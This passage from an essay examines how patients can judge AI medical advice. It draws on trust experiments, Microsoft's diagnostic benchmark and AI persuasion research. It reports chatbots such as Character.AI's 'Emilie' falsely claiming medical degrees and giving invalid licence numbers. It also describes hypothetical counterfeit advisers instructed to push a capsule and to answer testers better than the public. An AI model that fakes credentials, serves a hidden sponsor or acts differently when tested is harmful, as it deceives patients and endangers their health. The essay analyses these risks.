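The 44% is dated because GPT-3 is far behind current models. The finding about readers is probably less dated, though it may exaggerate how gullible they were. An answer counted as low in accuracy even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so some of these answers may have been reasonable. The doctors' answers may also have been unimpressive. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, points out that doctors tend to write on the forum voluntarily and may not give their most thorough answers there.

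Landrum and colleagues ran a larger and more recent experiment. In July 2025, they had 1,502 American adults read conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. They told some participants that the adviser was a human nurse replying through a patient portal, others that it was an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and the rest that it was ChatGPT.

| Average rating | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
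|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the person should follow it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

Participants believed the nurse more, but they considered all three advisers fairly competent. The "AI nurse" gained nothing from its supposed medical training.

The researchers also varied whether the advice sounded right. Some participants read that a person with chest discomfort should go straight to the emergency room, while others read that she should treat it as acid reflux because the details of her case made a heart attack unlikely. Both recommendations were accurate, but participants rated the surprising advice 0.34 points less credible on average, and 0.48 points less credible in the chest pain case. The effect was about the same whoever gave the advice.

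Judging advice by whether it sounds right protects people from absurd claims, but it fails when an expert knows something surprising, which is often the reason for asking one. Caution about the chest pain advice might still be sensible, because ignoring a heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital. The experiment contained no inaccurate medical advice, so it cannot show whether people can tell good AI advice from bad.

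People who were sceptical of doctors rated the "AI nurse" as slightly more competent than other people did. The correlation was only 0.18 and did not appear for ChatGPT, but it suggests that an openly artificial adviser might reach some people who have no doctor they trust, which would help them only if the advice was right.

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, found some evidence that patients in China who consult AI trust doctors more, not less. The 48 people they interviewed described using AI to judge how serious their symptoms were, prepare questions for the doctor and understand the diagnosis afterwards. In a survey of 546 others, people who rated AI explanations more highly were more likely to say that AI helped them confirm and understand their doctors' diagnoses, and people who said this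 also trusted doctors more. Through confirmation and understanding together, each extra point for the AI's explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with about 0.23 points more trust in doctors.

The survey can't show that AI caused the extra trust, because some people give everything high ratings. It also included only people who had seen a doctor or other health professional in the previous six months, so it left out anyone who had given up on doctors and relied on a chatbot instead.

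### Chatbots that claim a medical licence

With some chatbots, it is hard to tell an AI adviser from an invented expert. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose website Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie. The site described it as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

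The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. It said that judging whether medication could help was part of its job as a doctor, and claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London. When the investigator asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave an invalid licence number.

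Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April. Many of them may have treated the conversation as a game, so this figure does not show how many believed they were getting a psychiatrist's advice. The state does not have to prove that anyone did, because its law lets a court stop unlicensed medical practice without evidence that a particular person suffered harm.

Other companies' chatbots make similar claims. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that characters on five more websites gave a journalist false Pennsylvania licence numbers. On some sites, the journalist had to write a description to create the doctor character. The test shows that these systems will invent a licence number on request, but not how often users come across such characters by accident.

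When the Shapiro Administration, the state's government, announced the lawsuit, it said people deserve to know "who — or what" they are dealing with. It has also proposed requiring companies to remind users periodically that they are not talking to a human. A reminder would correct only part of the deception. A user who knows that Emilie is software might still think that its creators have tested how well it does a psychiatrist's job, or that a psychiatrist has checked its answers.

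### What it costs to refuse good advice

A cautious person who reads about Emilie and decides never to take medical advice from AI would be making a mistake if the AI is better than the alternative. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports on a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, in which Microsoft researchers' system diagnosed complex cases more than twice as accurately as general physicians.

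The test imitates a consultation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, explains that whoever makes the diagnosis decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on an answer. A separate language model has the case file and reveals information when asked. The 304 hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

Microsoft's diagnostic system got 83% of the cases in a complex diagnostic benchmark right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

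The emergency figures give a rough idea of how many correct diagnoses patients could miss by refusing the AI's advice. If the AI and the physician make their mistakes independently, then in 100 cases both would be right in about 38, only the AI in 42, only the physician in 9, and neither in 11. A patient who always sided with the physician when the two disagreed would miss 42 correct diagnoses, whereas one who always sided with the AI would miss 9. A physician who could recognise the correct diagnosis whenever either they or the AI suggested it would be right in 89 cases.

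In reality, the same cases are probably difficult for both, so they would be wrong together more often. This would reduce both the 42 and the 9, but the difference would stay at 33 because it depends only on the two accuracy rates. The physician would also have less to gain from hearing the AI's suggestion.

These figures do not apply directly to a patient's own care. The physicians worked alone, but specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases, according to an objection from the technology site TechCrunch relayed in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). A real patient may also forget a symptom or describe it badly, whereas the simulated case file is always complete. The study measured diagnoses, not whether anyone got better. Microsoft is planning a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system and physicians will assess them separately.

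Even so, a patient with a puzzling illness has good reason to show her doctor what such a system suggests. If the suggestion is wrong, the doctor may spot the mistake, and if it is right, the patient could get the correct treatment sooner.

Relying too heavily on an AI adviser can also cause harm when its advice is bad. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his claim that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs.

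### Why a persuasive answer proves little

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives patients good reasons not to simply believe whichever makes the better case when a chatbot and a doctor disagree. In its experiments, people in Britain rated how far they agreed with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them of it.

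The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to research the issues in advance. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points and the AI by about 12.9. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

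Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of factual claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

An argument's persuasiveness is evidence for its conclusion only if arguments for true conclusions tend to be more persuasive than arguments for false ones. The AI in these experiments argued for whatever position the researchers assigned. True conclusions may have more facts supporting them, but that advantage largely disappears if listeners can't tell real facts from invented ones. Goldman thought smooth delivery was a weak sign of expertise in people, and it seems at least as weak in AI.

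The experiments were about politics, and people may be more careful with their own health. The effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. But a patient can stop taking a medicine on the day she reads an answer, so even a short-lived effect could be enough to harm her.

Persuasion also changed what people did. In a further experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. Experiments on fake doctors have rarely measured behaviour of this kind. An AI this good at raising money for a charity might also be good at selling supplements, though nobody tested that here.

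### What a listener needs to know

If a listener can't rely on how convincing an answer is, she has to consider where it came from. The argument for this has five steps:

1. A listener who relies on testimony does not check the evidence herself, so her reason for believing an answer depends on what she knows about its source.
2. What she knows about a source, such as its score on a test, supports an answer only if the answer came from that source.
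3. A source that does well on average may do badly on her particular question.
4. A source that is able to answer correctly may still mislead her if that suits whoever controls it.
5. So she needs reason to think that she knows which system is speaking, that it is competent on this question, and that it is honest and not serving somebody else's interests at her expense.

The same argument applies to human experts. A viewer of the menopause video needed to know whether the speaker was really David Taylor-Robinson, whether a children's health specialist knows much about the menopause, and whether anyone was earning a commission.

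An AI adviser is harder to identify than a human one. A company can change a model while keeping its name, so a test from October may not describe the system that answers in December. The same model can also behave very differently under different instructions. The law firm Dechert notes that a user of Character.AI created Emilie. The company's model wrote the sentences, but a member of the public had decided to present them as a psychiatrist's. Someone who knew only which model they were using would not have known about that decision, the most important fact about Emilie.

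Honesty also needs a slightly different meaning for an AI system. A dishonest person knows the truth and tries to hide it, but it is unclear whether an AI system can intend anything. Either way, a patient needs to know whether the system gives her the answer best supported by the evidence it has, or whether its training or instructions push it towards something else, such as a sponsor's product.

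People don't need to be certain that an AI adviser is right before they believe it. These checks matter most when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse. Someone who asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg can reasonably skip all of them, because little depends on the answer.

### How a listener can find out

Goldman's five kinds of evidence about human experts (arguments, agreement, credentials, interests and track records) also apply to AI advisers, but some are stronger evidence for AI advisers than for human experts, and others are weaker. Arguments are weaker evidence, for the reasons that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

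**Track records** are much stronger evidence for an AI adviser than for a human one. Testers can have an AI system diagnose 304 difficult cases and repeat the test whenever the system changes, which would be impractical with a family doctor. A score of 83% on 304 cases has a margin of error of about four percentage points. For a doctor who got 36% right on 30 cases, the margin would be about 17 points.

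A precise score can still be a poor guide to a particular question. Ding and Wang cite a review which found that language models were only moderately accurate at judging how urgently people need care. The review also noted that researchers had mostly tested the technology and laypeople separately, so little is known about how well a patient and a chatbot do together. A listener should look for a test that resembles her own situation, ideally one run by someone other than the maker. Microsoft plans to share its test's code with researchers, which would help them check its results.

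**Agreement** is easy to collect, since a user can put the same question to five chatbots in a few minutes. But models that learned from much the same text are likely to share some mistakes. Suppose that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, so the odds that its answer is right are 4 to 1. A second model agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and repeats the same mistake 60% of the time when it is wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds by:

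0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5

The odds rise to 6 to 1, or about 86%. If a pharmacist also agrees 90% of the time when the chatbot is right, but repeats its mistake only 10% of the time, her agreement multiplies the original odds of 4 to 1 by 9, giving 36 to 1, or about 97%. These figures are invented, but they show why one independent opinion can be stronger evidence than several similar ones.

Microsoft's system works like a panel of AI "doctors" that propose, debate and check diagnoses. The 2025 paper reports that this approach raised the accuracy of various companies' models by 11 percentage points on average, so debate between similar advisers can expose mistakes. But the 83% already includes this benefit, so a patient should count even a unanimous conclusion as one opinion.

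**Credentials** are the easiest evidence to apply to a chatbot like Emilie. Chatbots do not go to medical school, so one that claims a medical degree has said something false, and its other claims deserve less trust. This is easy to remember, like the rule that hospital doctors in Taiwan do not sell medicine online. A useful credential for an AI adviser would be a published evaluation or a hospital's decision to use it, which a listener can confirm with the evaluator or the hospital.

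**Interests** are harder to see. A chatbot's owner may earn a commission on what it recommends, and a recommendation made during a helpful conversation may look less like an advertisement than a video that ends with a link to a shop. Users can find out how a company makes money, but they usually can't read the instructions it gives its model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind persuasive AI could influence people by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A company could do this without the AI saying anything false.

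### An accurate AI behind an invented doctor

Suppose a clinic has an AI system that gives excellent advice, but patients tend to ignore it. If the clinic gave the system a human face, called it "Dr Hale" and did not mention AI, patients might well listen more. In another of their experiments, Shekar and colleagues told people that an answer came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance. People trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had given them.

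If every answer is accurate, the deception may make patients healthier. But like viewers of a hospital presenter with a made-up career, they are relying on a doctor who does not exist. They have no reason to look up the system's test results, which are the best evidence for its answers.

Calling an AI a doctor is likely to make people misjudge when to rely on it, and they can rely on it too little as well as too much. A patient with a rare disease might trust an AI called "Dr Hale" only as much as an ordinary GP, although the system could be far better than a GP at diagnosing such diseases. Another patient might rely on it too much because she assumes it would notice how ill she looks, which a text-based system cannot do.

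Judging by the results for the "AI nurse", the deception could also fail with patients who distrust doctors. Patients who discovered it might start to doubt the clinic's human doctors. That last point is a guess based on research into fakes of people, since no experiment seems to have tested it with an accurate AI.

### A surgeon's authorised double

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has tried a more honest way to give AI a doctor's face. *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education*, the pilot study in which people who had seen deepfakes gave higher ratings, tested a replica of a plastic surgeon with 30 patients who already knew him. The researchers made the replica from only photographs and 15 seconds of the surgeon's voice, using HeyGen, the service Maldita used for its fake of John Mearsheimer.

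Patients asked the replica about recovery from surgery, such as how to manage pain. A language model matched each question to one of ten topics, and the replica then played a recorded answer that the surgical team had approved. It handled 297 of 300 questions correctly. In two of the three failures, it played the wrong answer.

All 30 patients said they found the replica trustworthy. The researchers had told them it was an AI. They also had good reason to think its answers were competent, because their surgeon's team had approved each one, and the hospital had an interest in their recovery. In effect, the AI was delivering the surgeon's advice.

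With only 30 patients, the perfect score is compatible with as many as one in ten patients in general distrusting the replica. The researchers paid participants $100 each and showed them a system that almost always gave approved answers, so the study can't show whether participants would have noticed bad advice. The researchers credit openness about AI with increasing trust, but they had no comparison group of patients who weren't told about the AI.

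A double that writes its own answers could look and sound exactly the same, but the surgeon might have agreed to the use of his face without seeing any of the answers. Patients would then need evidence about the model's competence, while his face would suggest that he vouched for every sentence. Hospitals may feel pressure to use such doubles, because patients in the pilot asked for a wider range of questions and for advice about their own operations.

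A hospital that offers an AI double of a surgeon could tell patients whether the surgeon has approved its answers. The labels "Your surgeon approved this answer" and "AI wrote this answer and your surgeon has not seen it" are much more useful to a patient than "AI-generated". If the double gives both kinds of answer, the hospital should label each one.

### A counterfeit of a good AI adviser

Fakers could also impersonate AI advisers with good reputations. For example, a seller could put the name and logo of a well-tested medical AI on a website that runs a different, cheap model. The seller could instruct that model to answer most questions sensibly but recommend a certain capsule to anyone with joint pain.

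A careful user who looked up the adviser would find excellent and genuine test results, but they would belong to another system. Taylor-Robinson's credentials were also genuine, but had nothing to do with the probiotic. The better the real adviser performs, the more valuable its name is to the seller. Tests of AI systems therefore protect users only if the users can also tell which system they are using.

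Copying an AI adviser may be easier than copying a doctor. Many AI advisers communicate only in text, so someone selling a counterfeit does not need to clone a face or voice. Users cannot reliably recognise an adviser by its style, because one model can imitate another. Someone who has used the genuine adviser for months might notice that the counterfeit does not remember earlier conversations, but a new user would have nothing to compare it with.

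The simplest protection is to open the adviser through the company's own app or website rather than through a link in an advertisement. Companies could also sign their advisers' answers, as hospitals can sign videos with provenance records. The signature would also need to cover the model's instructions, because a seller could instruct the genuine model to recommend the capsule.

No experiment seems to have tested how often counterfeits of AI advisers would deceive users, or whether warnings about them would make users doubt genuine ones, so this case has to be extrapolated from fakes of people. Warnings about deepfakes made people more suspicious of genuine videos, and warnings about counterfeit chatbots might have a similar effect. But a warning to use the official app gives people a way to distinguish genuine chatbots from counterfeits, and the simple deepfake warnings offered no comparable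 help.

### Whether only accuracy matters

Some people may object that concern about who is speaking is a distraction. A patient wants to know what is wrong with her, and if a system gives the right answer, her recovery does not depend on whether the answer came from Microsoft, from "Dr Hale" or from a website with a stolen logo. They are right that accuracy is what she ultimately needs, and that it would be foolish to reject a correct diagnosis merely because a machine made it.

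Someone who needs an AI adviser can't judge for herself whether its answer is accurate. She has to estimate its accuracy from what she knows about the source, using the same calculation as for videos of experts.

As before, suppose that the genuine source is right 90% of the time and anything else is right 20% of the time. If she uses the official app and has a 98% chance of reaching the genuine system, an answer is about 89% likely to be true. If she follows a link in an advertisement and has only a 50% chance of reaching it, the figure is 55%. Raising the genuine system's accuracy to 99% would increase the figure to 97% on the app, but only to about 60% through the link. So which system she reaches matters even if she cares only about accuracy.

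A defender of the objection could reply that testers should measure the accuracy of the website itself, whoever owns it. If investigators asked it 1,000 questions from patients and found that 980 of the answers were right, a user would apparently not need to know which model wrote them. This is a good reply, and such a test would be very useful for a site whose owner is anonymous.

It does not remove the need to ask about interests, though. The 20 wrong answers might all be about joint pain, because the owner sells a capsule for it. The site would then be 98% accurate overall but always wrong for the people the owner wanted to mislead. An owner who recognised the testers could also give them better answers than the public gets. Testers would have to pose as ordinary patients, as the Pennsylvania investigator did, and ask many questions about whatever the owner sells.
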